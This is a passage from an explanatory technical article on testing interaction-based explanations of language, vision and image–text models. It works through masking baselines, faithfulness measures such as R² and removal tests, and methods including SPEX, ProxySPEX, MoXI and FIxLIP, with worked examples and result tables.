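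A simple computation can also produce a long list. The attention layer described earlier averages one number per token, with 6 for "excellent" and 0 for each of nine neutral words. If we replace each hidden word with a mask token of value 0, the output is 0.6 whenever "excellent" is visible, and one interaction describes the output in every case. If we instead block attention to the hidden words, the output is 6 divided by the number of visible words whenever "excellent" is visible. The AND list then has 512 interactions, one for every group of words that contains "excellent", with sizes from 6 down to 0.6. All of them pass the 5 per cent threshold, even though the layer still does the same averaging.

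Qin and colleagues replaced hidden words with different special tokens in different models. They used a padding token meant for images in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and a text padding token in the smaller Qwen3 models and Qwen3-32B. Differences between Qwen3 models of different sizes in the published comparisons may therefore partly reflect the choice of mask.

The choice of players can change the list just as much. Suppose "never" is not among the ten chosen words and always stays visible. Revealing "fails" then raises the output from −1 to +2, so "fails" gets an individual effect of +3, whereas the AND-only list gave it −2. The interaction between the two words is no longer on the list, although the positive score still requires both.

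To show that a model contains a distinct mechanism for "lay eggs," researchers would need evidence from inside the network. They could look for the components that produce this interaction, disable them, and check whether only this interaction disappears.

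## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to a language model

Most researchers test an explanation by changing the input, using the explanation to predict the new output, and comparing the prediction with the model's actual output. Unlike disabling parts of the network, this doesn't require access to the weights or a guess about which parts to disable. Researchers use several such tests, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

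### The tests, worked through on three words

The three-word game from earlier is small enough to calculate the tests by hand. These are its outputs again:

| none | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +4 |

The most common test is R² on masks that the fit didn't use. If g(S) is the output that the explanation predicts when the players in S are visible, then

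R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − g(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²

where both sums run over the test masks and v̄ is the model's average output. We already know two values for this game: 0.25 for the best single-word formula and 0.95 once the formula includes the pair "never fails". (With only eight masks, none is left over for testing, so these values use all of them.)

Adding up the Shapley values predicts the model's outputs worse than always guessing their average. The values are 1.5, 1 and 1.5, so they predict +3 for "never impress", but the model gives −1. Over all eight masks, the squared errors total 44, while the squared distances of the outputs from their average total 29.9. R² is therefore 1 − 44/29.9 = −0.47. These Shapley values are exact, so the errors don't come from estimation. Thies and colleagues measured ProxySHAP's accuracy by how close its estimated scores are to exact ones, which is therefore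 different from measuring faithfulness.

A removal test hides the r players that matter most according to the explanation. Kang and colleagues define its score as

Removal(r) = |v(all) − v(S\*)| / |v(all)|

where S\* is the input with r players hidden for which the explanation predicts the largest change. For r = 1, the Shapley values of "never" and "impress" are tied. Hiding "never" takes the output from 4 to −1, a score of 1.25, but hiding "impress" only lowers it to 2, a score of 0.5. The Faith-Banzhaf formula with pairs predicts the largest change for "never" or "fails", and hiding either one scores 1.25. With single scores, finding S\* only takes sorting. With interactions, it takes a search over sets of players, which Butler and colleagues solve as an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

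Insertion and deletion curves, used earlier to compare SLALOM with SHAP, are made by revealing or hiding the players in order of importance. Here the curves plot the model's output itself, so a high average is good for insertion and a low average is good for deletion. The table compares a ranking by Shapley value with one that puts the strongest pair first.

| Ranking | Insertion | Average | Deletion | Average |
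|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, impress, fails | 0, −1, −1, 4 | 0.5 | 4, −1, −2, 0 | 0.25 |
| never, fails, impress | 0, −1, 2, 4 | 1.25 | 4, −1, 2, 0 | 1.25 |

Ranking the pair "never" and "fails" first does better on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test, because hiding both words leaves only the positive word "impress". The curves also need a single ranking of players, so they don't reflect the size or sign of the group scores.

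*Sufficiency* measures how much of the output survives when only a selected set of players is visible, and *comprehensiveness* measures what happens to the output when that set is removed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both measures to generated text by using a separate model to check whether the newly generated text still implies the original sentence. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect under every method, because a language model can often produce plausible text from memory. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the explanation chose the wrong sentences. The paper treats low comprehensiveness as good, but high values are good in the older ERASER benchmark, so a report should state which direction is better.

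Finally, we can compare the explanation with evidence that people marked. Kang and colleagues take the r strongest groups and average the share of each group that consists of marked sentences:

Recovery@r = (1/r) Σ |marked ∩ groupᵢ| / |groupᵢ|

If people marked sentences 3 and 7, and the two strongest groups are {3, 7} and {7, 12}, the score is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The group {3} alone would score 1, although it misses sentence 7. A perfect score is sometimes impossible. For example, three marked sentences form only seven different groups, so a list of ten groups with up to three sentences each can score at most 0.9.

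### How well SPEX predicts masked inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and on 100 examples each from DROP and HotpotQA with Llama-3.2-3B. DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The players were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. Each input had 10,000 random test masks, which replaced hidden text with an unknown-word token.

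The table shows average R² for selected lengths. "Best linear fit" is the better of LIME and a regression that estimates Banzhaf values. "Faith-Banzhaf" is the best result among the orders the researchers could compute, from two to four.

| Task | Players | SPEX | Best linear fit | Faith-Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
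| Reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – | −1.17 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | −6.77 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | – | 0.14 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | −5.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
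| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | −0.31 |

SPEX beat the linear fits at every length. For reviews, its lead in R² peaked at 0.25 for those of 32 to 63 words and fell to 0.12 for those of more than 512 words. The paper's chart shows slightly smaller leads for long reviews, down to 0.09. The decline could mean that interactions matter less in long texts or that SPEX finds a smaller share of them, and we can't tell which from R².

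For reviews with more than 1,024 words, SPEX's formulas used only about 82 coefficients on average, yet predicted the output better than a regression with a weight for every word, which is good evidence of sparsity.

SPEX is not clearly more accurate than other interaction methods. Faith-Banzhaf was slightly better on reviews of 16 to 31 words and on two of the four HotpotQA groups. SPEX's advantage is that it still runs when there are too many pairs and triples to list.

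Some of the numbers should be read with caution. Each length group contains only 20 reviews, so a difference of a few hundredths could be due to chance, however many masks each review has. SPEX also scored 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but texts of up to 11 words had a budget of about 16,000 calls and at most 2,048 possible masks, so nearly all their test masks must also have been in the data used for fitting.

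The removal test gave a similar ranking. With 32 to 63 players, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on reviews and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. However, hiding three to seven players changed the output by only about 1 per cent on DROP and half a per cent on HotpotQA, so a better choice of players made little practical difference to the model's answer on these two question-answering tasks.

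### Why the baseline matters so much

For the longest reviews, SPEX leads SHAP by 18 and the best linear fit by 0.12. SHAP and the linear fit both give one score per word, so the lack of interactions can't explain the difference between them.

SHAP does badly because Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the complete and the fully masked input, so half of the words account for half of that difference on average. As an invented example, suppose the model outputs −2 for a fully masked review and +4 for the complete one. The Shapley values then predict an average of +1 for half-masked reviews. If the model's actual outputs for these reviews average +3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared error is at least 2² = 4. The variance is only 0.25, so R² is at most 1 − 4/0.25 = −15.

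A linear fit with a free constant avoids most of this error without any interaction terms. In the three-word game, replacing the Shapley values with the best linear fit raises R² from −0.47 to 0.25, and adding the pair term raises it to 0.95. A paper that compared the pair formula only with SHAP would attribute the full 1.42 gain in R² to interactions, although about half of it comes from fitting the single scores to a different target.

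Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values aren't meant to predict masked outputs, so they can still be a valid way to divide up a prediction when their R² is negative, but they are a weak baseline for this test. The same is true of some interaction indices. Third-order Shapley–Taylor scores had an R² of −711 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, probably more because of noisy estimates than a flaw in the index.

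### ProxySPEX against LASSO

Butler and colleagues chose the harder comparison and tested ProxySPEX against LASSO fitted to the same number of masks. They used 20 film reviews and 50 examples from each of three other data sets: DROP, HotpotQA and MS-COCO, a collection of captioned pictures. Each example had between 60 and 512 players and 1,000 test masks.

ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO on average. As the number of training masks grew from 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n), LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. LASSO fits a single-score formula, and every such formula has a limit on how well it can predict the outputs, which is 0.25 in the three-word game. Once LASSO has found nearly the best weights, more masks can't help it. If a more flexible formula keeps improving on new masks, the outputs must contain a predictable part that no set of single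 scores can capture.

SPEX did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper, as it needed the larger budgets just to compete with LASSO. Even at the largest budget, it beat LASSO on the removal test only for film reviews, while ProxySPEX beat LASSO on all four data sets. The number of calls explains much of SPEX's weaker performance. For a 300-word text, the budgets ran from about 4,900 to 19,700 calls, whereas SPEX's standard settings require about 35,000. A user limited to a few thousand calls may therefore get a better explanation from a linear formula than from SPEX, even when interactions matter.

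The paper doesn't establish how well ProxySPEX works on larger language models. The main text names two Llama models with 8 billion parameters for HotpotQA and DROP, but the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B for both.

### The test masks resemble the training masks

LASSO, the Banzhaf regression and ProxySPEX learn from masks that hide each player with probability one half, and SPEX's structured masks also hide about half of the players. The test masks also hide each player with probability one half. Banzhaf values are defined by the best linear fit to such masks, so with enough data no other set of single scores can beat them on this test. SHAP would have this advantage if the test masks followed the weights that define Shapley values.

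High R² on random masks therefore shows that a method learned what it was trained on. This is a useful test, because a formula with too many terms would fail it. But nearly all random masks of a long review hide about half of its words, so a formula with an R² of 0.76 on such masks could still poorly predict the effect of deleting three words, which is probably what a reader wants to know. Additional test masks that hide 5 or 10 per cent of the words would check this directly.

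An explanation can also accurately predict a model's outputs on masked inputs that aren't meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. *Agreement* means the scores predict the effects of a chosen set of input changes, within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means the model's training covered inputs changed in this way. R² measures only agreement. If a model behaves erratically when half of its input is missing, an explanation with high R² accurately describes that erratic behaviour.

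Few deployed models meet the second condition, but repeating the test with a different replacement for the hidden words is a useful check.

### Random controls and a second replacement

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested attention and gradient scores for single tokens, not interactions, but both of their controls would also work for groups of tokens.

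Their test keeps the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and changes the rest. It then calculates how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's score for its original answer. In the researchers' example, the model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation's set has higher retention than 46 of them, its *win rate* is 92 per cent.

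Replacing the remaining words with words from other texts, instead of deleting them, lowers the score to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 per cent. For attention scores on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86 per cent with deletion and 43 per cent with replacement, while Qwen 2.5 had about 77 per cent with both. Changing the method moved 5 of 28 model and task combinations across the 55 per cent threshold that the researchers use for positive evidence.

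Comparing against random sets matters because removing almost anything from an input damages the output. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method did worse than random sets, although several were just below 50 per cent. Some of these explanations would have looked acceptable without the comparison.

The same paper tests whether particular steps in a model's written reasoning matter for the answer, using larger models including Llama-70B, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. In 53 of 120 comparisons, the raw effect of removing steps and the win rate against random steps led to different conclusions. In 49 of these, only the raw effect was favourable. For Llama-70B on one set of common-sense questions, the raw effect of removing the chosen steps was 0.95, but the win rate was 19 per cent.

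A matching control for an interaction explanation would compare the effect of hiding the strongest pairs of words with the effect of hiding random pairs. It would also help to test pairs of the words with the highest single scores. If hiding those pairs has the same effect as hiding the strongest pairs, the pair scores haven't improved the choice of words.

### Agreement with human evidence

Kang and colleagues used the HotpotQA annotations to compare SPEX with third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. Among the ten strongest groups, SPEX's recovery rate for sentences that people had marked was 6 to 9 percentage points higher than the other two methods' at all three budgets, which ranged from 1,344 to 21,504 calls. All the methods had low rates, of about 30 per cent or less. One example had 128 sentences and a question about which weekday a magazine comes out. SPEX's strongest triple was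 exactly the three marked sentences.

Agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, which can differ from faithfulness. In the same paper, on HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, third-order Faith-Banzhaf predicted the model's outputs better than SPEX did (0.72 against 0.67), but SPEX agreed more with the annotations. A model may reach the right answer from one sentence and its own memory. A faithful explanation would then leave out the other annotated sentences and score lower on agreement.

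Basu and Chakraborty measured the correlation between win rate and overlap with human annotations in three models, using about 400 examples per model. All three correlations were between -0.04 and 0.04. A sample of this size could miss a true correlation smaller than about 0.14, but even with a correlation of 0.14, human annotations would be nearly useless as a substitute for a faithfulness test.

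### Models with known rules

If we know which inputs a model has to combine, we can check directly whether an explanation finds them. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) does this with small networks trained to recognise artificial languages with known rules. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on training and test strings, so they must have learned the rules or something equivalent. The reported results come from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, but the researchers saw similar results with transformers.

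In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so they are the only pair that matters. In the second language, strings consist of round and square brackets that have to close in the right order, so each bracket should interact most with its partner.

The score is the *average relative rank*. For each symbol, the researchers rank its interactions with all the other symbols and record the position of the correct partner, from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest. Random rankings average about 0.5.

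They then applied the same methods to RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Because no one knows the rules this model uses, they used grammatical structure as a stand-in and checked whether each word interacted most with its grammatical parent, such as a subject with its verb. The table's columns give the replacement for hidden symbols.

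| Method | First two symbols: zeros | First two symbols: valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type | Brackets: sampled to fit the rest | English: zeros | English: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the pair | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| SII | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
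| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – | – |

The replacement mattered at least as much as the method. With vectors of zeros as the replacement, no method in the table reliably found the rule in either artificial language. With a suitable replacement, the SII and Shapley–Taylor recovered both rules almost perfectly.

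The best replacement for brackets was the other type, so that "(" became "[" and ")" became "]". We can see why by giving valid strings an output of 1 and invalid strings 0. Replacing one bracket of a matching pair makes the string invalid, but replacing both makes it valid again. The four-call test gives

1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2

For two brackets that aren't partners, replacing both leaves two mismatches, so the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The true partner stands out, but only because the researchers designed the replacement around the rule they were looking for. We rarely know enough about a language model's behaviour to design replacements this way.

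In Jumelet and Zuidema's tests, Archipelago, which scores a group by keeping only that group visible, found the first two symbols perfectly when the replacements came from invalid strings. Integrated Hessians did so when they came from valid strings. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that both methods consistently failed.

Success on artificial languages didn't predict the results on English. Zeros had been among the worst replacements for brackets but gave some of the best scores for English. No method scored close to 1. The methods may have missed interactions that RoBERTa uses, or RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical parents than linguists would expect, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. For one method, scores were clearly lower on longer sentences (a correlation of −0.38), which is unsurprising because each word has more possible partners.

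Known rules provide the strongest check of whether a method finds the right groups, but we still know only which strings the network accepts. Two networks could accept the same strings and compute the answer differently, and no test in this section would distinguish them.

### Testing with ordinary edits

An explanation fitted to masked inputs can also be used to predict how the model responds to edits that leave normal text. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92 per cent of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

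In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with synonyms. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This result is persuasive because the edited puzzle is ordinary English and the experiment could easily have failed. But it comes from a single puzzle, and the article reports no controls. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether the effect depends on all four words, and replacing four unrelated words would show whether any rewording helps.

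Llama-3.2-3B got the same puzzle right 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative single-word scores to many words in the final sentence, a remark about not having stretched, while SHAP gave positive scores to many of the later words. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, as SPEX's scores suggested. This is stronger evidence for SPEX's single-word scores than for its interactions.

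### Tests on larger models

Recent tests on larger language models mostly examine single scores or small samples. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used perturbation curves on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with 500 examples from two data sets. Its graph-based scores beat simpler ones in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. Such curves can show that one ranking is better than another, but not whether pair scores predict joint effects.

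The Gemma 3 pair scores of Baniecki and colleagues have had only the small plausibility check described earlier. The trolley puzzle test on GPT-4o mini is therefore one of the few cases where someone changed the input of a widely used commercial model to test a specific interaction. The R² results come from much smaller models and may not carry over to the far more capable systems of late 2026.

### A minimum set of tests

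A study that presents interaction explanations of a language model should report at least the following:

- R² on about 1,000 masks that played no part in the fit, for masks that hide half of the players and for masks that hide about as many as a user would remove. The range across inputs matters as much as the average.
- The same R² for a linear formula with a free constant, fitted to the same masks. For inputs with up to about 60 players, second-order Faith-Banzhaf is a useful additional baseline.
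- The effect of hiding the top r players, compared with the effect that the explanation predicted and with the effects of at least 50 random sets of the same size.
- All of these results with a second replacement for hidden players.
- For any interaction that supports an important conclusion, an edit in ordinary words, along with edits that change only some of the group's members.

Computing R² alone with two levels of masking and two replacements takes about 4,000 model calls per input, roughly as many as ProxySPEX uses to explain a 100-word text. In a large study, it is reasonable to run the full set of tests on only a random sample of inputs.

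## Explaining vision transformers and image–text models

Neighbouring patches of an image often show much the same thing. A heat map may give high scores to eight patches of a duck's feathers, but if a vision transformer receives only those eight, the last seven may add little to the first. The interactions between such patches are negative, like the interaction between the two documents with the same date, and ranking patches by their individual scores ignores these interactions.

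### Choosing patches one at a time

Sumiyasu and colleagues built their method, MoXI (Model eXplanation by Interactions), around this problem. MoXI starts with every patch hidden, tries revealing each patch on its own, and keeps the one that gives the image's class the highest confidence. It then tries each remaining patch next to the first, again keeps the best, and continues in this way. If S is the set of patches chosen so far, the gain from adding patch b has two parts:

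v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) = [v(b) − v(nothing)] + [v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) − v(b) + v(nothing)]

The first bracket is the patch's own effect, and the second is its interaction with the chosen patches, which are treated as one player. A patch with a large individual effect adds nothing if this interaction is equally large and negative. The search therefore accounts for interactions without calculating any of them separately.

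Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with a task called SET-SUM, where the output is the sum of the *different* numbers in a collection, so 2, 2 and 1 give 3. For a picture of four squares showing 8, 8, 6 and 3, a perfect model outputs 17. The second 8 has an effect of 8 on its own, but its interaction with the first 8 is 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8, so adding it to the first 8 doesn't change the output. The table shows the output as the squares are revealed in each ranking's order.

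| Ranking | Order | Output after 1, 2, 3 and 4 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Own effect | 8, 8, 6, 3 | 8, 8, 14, 17 |
| Shapley value | 6, 8, 8, 3 | 6, 14, 14, 17 |
| MoXI | 8, 6, 3, 8 | 8, 14, 17, 17 |

The two 8s share the credit for their number, so each has a Shapley value of 4. They rank next to each other, below the 6 and above the 3.

Sumiyasu and colleagues also ran this task on pictures of four handwritten digits, with a convolutional network trained to output the sum. MoXI gave higher accuracy than the other two rankings when two or three digits were visible. Every test picture contained its largest digit twice, which they describe as the most favourable case for using interactions. The experiment confirms how the method works but doesn't measure how often redundancy matters in ordinary photographs.

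### Eight patches out of 196

For this test, they used ViT-T, a small vision transformer, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, that the model classified correctly. They removed the hidden patches from the token sequence and measured how often the model still chose the right class with about 8 of the 196 patches (4 per cent of the picture) visible.

| Patches chosen by | Accuracy with 4% visible |
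|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% |
| Shapley values | 25% |
| Attention rollout | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one heat map. Grad-CAM weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score.

A second version of MoXI starts instead from the complete image and repeatedly hides the patch whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. Hiding 10 per cent of the patches this way cut accuracy to 16 per cent, while hiding the same share according to Grad-CAM or attention rollout left it at about 79 per cent.

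The two versions can highlight different parts of the same picture. For a photograph of a duck on the sea, the first version chose patches of both the duck and the water, and the second chose only the duck. A patch of water adds information that another patch of duck doesn't when almost everything is hidden, but removing the water from the full picture doesn't change the model's answer. Which patches are most important therefore depends on whether the others are visible.

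The 90 per cent figure is not a fair measure of how much better MoXI explains the model, because MoXI's search optimises nearly the same thing that the test measures. MoXI chooses patches by running the model on masked pictures and checking its confidence in the right class. The test then checks whether the model picks the right class on those same masked pictures. The other methods rank patches without trying out these sets. The Shapley values were also estimated from 200 random samples, so noise may account for part of their lower score. The result does show that a very small set of patches is often enough for this model to pick the right class, and that a simple search finds such sets.

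Because MoXI's search has nearly 200 candidates at every step, it may find a combination of patches that happens to trigger the right class without showing much of the object. The search normally stops as soon as the right class ranks first, when the model's confidence may still be very low. Sumiyasu and colleagues found that the prediction could switch between several classes if they kept adding patches. Their code has an optional minimum confidence to keep the search from stopping too early.

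A fairer test is to damage the chosen patches in a way the search didn't use. Instead of hiding the patches, the researchers covered them with strong noise, fog or one of 17 other kinds of corruption. Accuracy again fell faster with MoXI's ranking than with the others. The exception was adversarial noise, a tiny change to the pixels designed to cause an error, where attention rollout did slightly better. MoXI's advantage on ordinary corruptions is good evidence that the patches it chooses matter to the model and aren't just an artefact of masking.

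MoXI also takes relatively little computation. Ranking all 196 patches takes 19,306 model calls, but choosing six takes only 1,161. For half of the test pictures, the model needed six or fewer patches to reach the right class. The search took an average of 0.6 seconds per picture, compared with 17.9 seconds for the Shapley estimates.

### How transformers and convolutional networks combine image parts

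MoXI returns one sufficient set of patches, but a picture may contain many. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched for several such sets in each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted a set as sufficient if it kept at least 90 per cent of the model's confidence on the complete picture and no smaller set inside it reached that threshold. They used a coarse grid of 49 patches to reduce the risk of accidental combinations, and they replaced hidden patches with a blurred version of the picture.

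They then removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. The table shows averages per picture for five of their models.

| Model | Type | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Smaller sets that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
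| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | Transformer that learned partly from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call Swin-T and DeiT-S *compositional* because they build up confidence from many patches and lose it gradually as patches are removed. ResNet50-C2 is more *disjunctive* because any of several small sets of patches is enough for a confident prediction, but each set loses most of its effect when one patch is missing. In the terms used earlier, a disjunctive model has AND interactions within each set and OR interactions between sets. A heat map should lose less information for a compositional model, since the effects of its patches are closer to additive, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

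Part of the difference in the last column comes from set size, since a set of eight patches has 256 subsets and a set of six has only 64. But set size can't explain a surprising effect of normalisation, the step that rescales a network's internal features. Transformers usually rescale all the features of one input together (layer normalisation), while older convolutional networks rescale each feature separately across a batch of pictures (batch normalisation). Switching a version of ConvNeXt-T from layer to batch normalisation cut the count from 3,090 to 673, while the sufficient sets stayed at about 6.5 patches. The same switch cut the count for a version of Swin-T from 4,276 to 943.

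So we can't infer how a model combines image parts from its use of attention. Behavior also varies a lot around the averages. Jiang and colleagues stress that any of these networks can behave either way on a particular picture, and that on many pictures they all use similar patches.

Transformers seem better suited to explanations that hide patches. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which DeiT-S kept 70 per cent accuracy after the researchers removed a random half of each picture, while an older ResNet50 fell to 0.1 per cent. Such a transformer's output for a half-hidden picture is therefore more likely to reflect the remaining patches, though the shift towards "healthy" on masked brain scans shows that this doesn't always happen.

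### FIxLIP: patches and words as players

Image–text models such as CLIP take a caption as well as an image, and the output to explain is the similarity between the two. A heat map can't show which word the model matched with which image patch.

FIxLIP, which Baniecki and colleagues developed for this problem, treats every patch and every text token as a player. It fits a surrogate with a constant, one score per player and one score per pair:

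similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the visible players and the second over pairs of visible players. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP divides a picture into 49 patches, so with an 11-token caption there are 60 players. The surrogate then has 1,831 numbers: the constant, 60 single scores, 539 scores for pairs of a patch and a text token, 1,176 for pairs of patches, and 55 for pairs of text tokens. FIxLIP fits them by minimising the squared error on p-weighted masks. At p = 0.5 the result is second-order Faith-Banzhaf.

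Fitting so many numbers takes many masked inputs. Because CLIP has separate encoders for pictures and captions, FIxLIP can encode each masked picture and each masked caption once, then compare every masked picture with every masked caption. Each comparison is between two vectors and takes almost no time. For the 60 players above, encoding about 6,450 masked pictures and 325 masked captions takes about 6,800 encoder runs, and comparing them all gives 2.1 million similarity values.

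These values contain less information than 2.1 million independent masks would, because each masked caption appears in 6,450 of them. Baniecki and colleagues proved limits on how much this reuse reduces precision when estimating the surrogate's average error. In this example, the 2.1 million values give as much precision as somewhere between about 300 and 2.1 million independent ones. This range is very wide, so the case for crosswise masking rests mainly on the experiments. For a given number of values, crosswise masking made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about 5 times faster.

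The trick requires independent masks for the picture and the caption, which p-weighted masks provide automatically. Shapley weights depend on the total number of visible players, and Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether these weights can be split into a separate part for each. They therefore gave the Shapley version of FIxLIP 131,072 ordinary masks, which took about as long to evaluate as 2.1 million crosswise values.

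### The pointing game

The researchers tested whether explanations match words with the right parts of a picture by arranging ImageNet photographs in two-by-two grids and writing captions that named one to four of the objects. In a grid showing a cat, a goldfish, a plane and a pizza, the word "cat" should have positive interactions with the patches in the cat's quarter and negative interactions with the rest. The score is the share of all interactions between words and patches, weighted by size, that have the expected sign.

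Suppose "cat" has a total interaction of +3 with the cat's quarter, +1 with the plane's, −1 with the pizza's and 0 with the goldfish's. The +3 and −1 have the right sign, so the score for this word is (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.8.

The next table shows average scores for CLIP ViT-B/32 over 500 inputs. Grad-ECLIP makes gradient-based heat maps for CLIP, and exCLIP is the gradient method described earlier.

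| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Heat maps do nearly as well with one object but can hardly succeed with four, because they give each patch only one score for all four words. If every patch score is positive, each patch is right for one word and wrong for the other three, so the result is 0.25 whatever the scores are. Baniecki and colleagues call the game a sanity check. It shows that single scores can't express which word belongs to which object, but not that heat maps are bad at what they can express.

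The reported random baseline of 0.25 is right for scores that are all positive, but pair scores with random signs would get about 0.5, since half would have the expected sign by chance. The pair methods should be compared with 0.5, and they still score well above it.

Another limitation is that the game assumes the model can tell the objects apart. If CLIP confused the goldfish with the pizza, a faithful explanation would show that confusion and lose points. The same problem affects comparisons between models. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 for CLIP and 0.89 for SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same nominal size. The higher score may mean that SigLIP-2 matches words to objects better, or that a pairwise formula fits it better.

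### Insertion and deletion curves for pairs

Pair scores don't provide the single ranking that insertion and deletion curves usually need, so FIxLIP selects new sets at every size. For each number k, it uses the explanation to find the set of k players with the highest predicted similarity and the set with the lowest, then runs CLIP on both. The measure is the area between the two curves, so a random explanation scores about zero. Checking every set would take too long, so FIxLIP builds them with a greedy search much like MoXI's, but uses the surrogate's predictions instead of the model's outputs.

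The chosen sets don't have to contain one another. In one picture of a man and a child in a restaurant, the set with the lowest predicted similarity kept the words "man" and "child smiling" but hid the faces. CLIP's similarity score for the picture and caption then fell below its score for two fully masked inputs. This choice is harder to reach from a heat map, because the words and the faces all rank as important and are removed early. For insertion, leaving out redundant players raised the similarity above that of the complete input.

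Across 1,000 captioned pictures from MS COCO, FIxLIP had the largest area between the curves, while exCLIP and Grad-ECLIP failed to find good sets. As expected, FIxLIP did better at p = 0.7 when up to half of the input was missing, and at p = 0.3 when more than half was missing. The test used the 1,000 pictures for which the models gave the highest similarities, so it doesn't cover badly matched captions, which a developer might most want explained.

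A third test gave a similar result. The researchers ranked random masks by the similarity each explanation predicted, then compared that ranking with the real one. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for methods such as Grad-ECLIP and exCLIP. FIxLIP did better, but it also learned from masks like these, so it had the same advantage as LASSO and ProxySPEX in the earlier tests on text.

### Why exCLIP wins one test and loses the other

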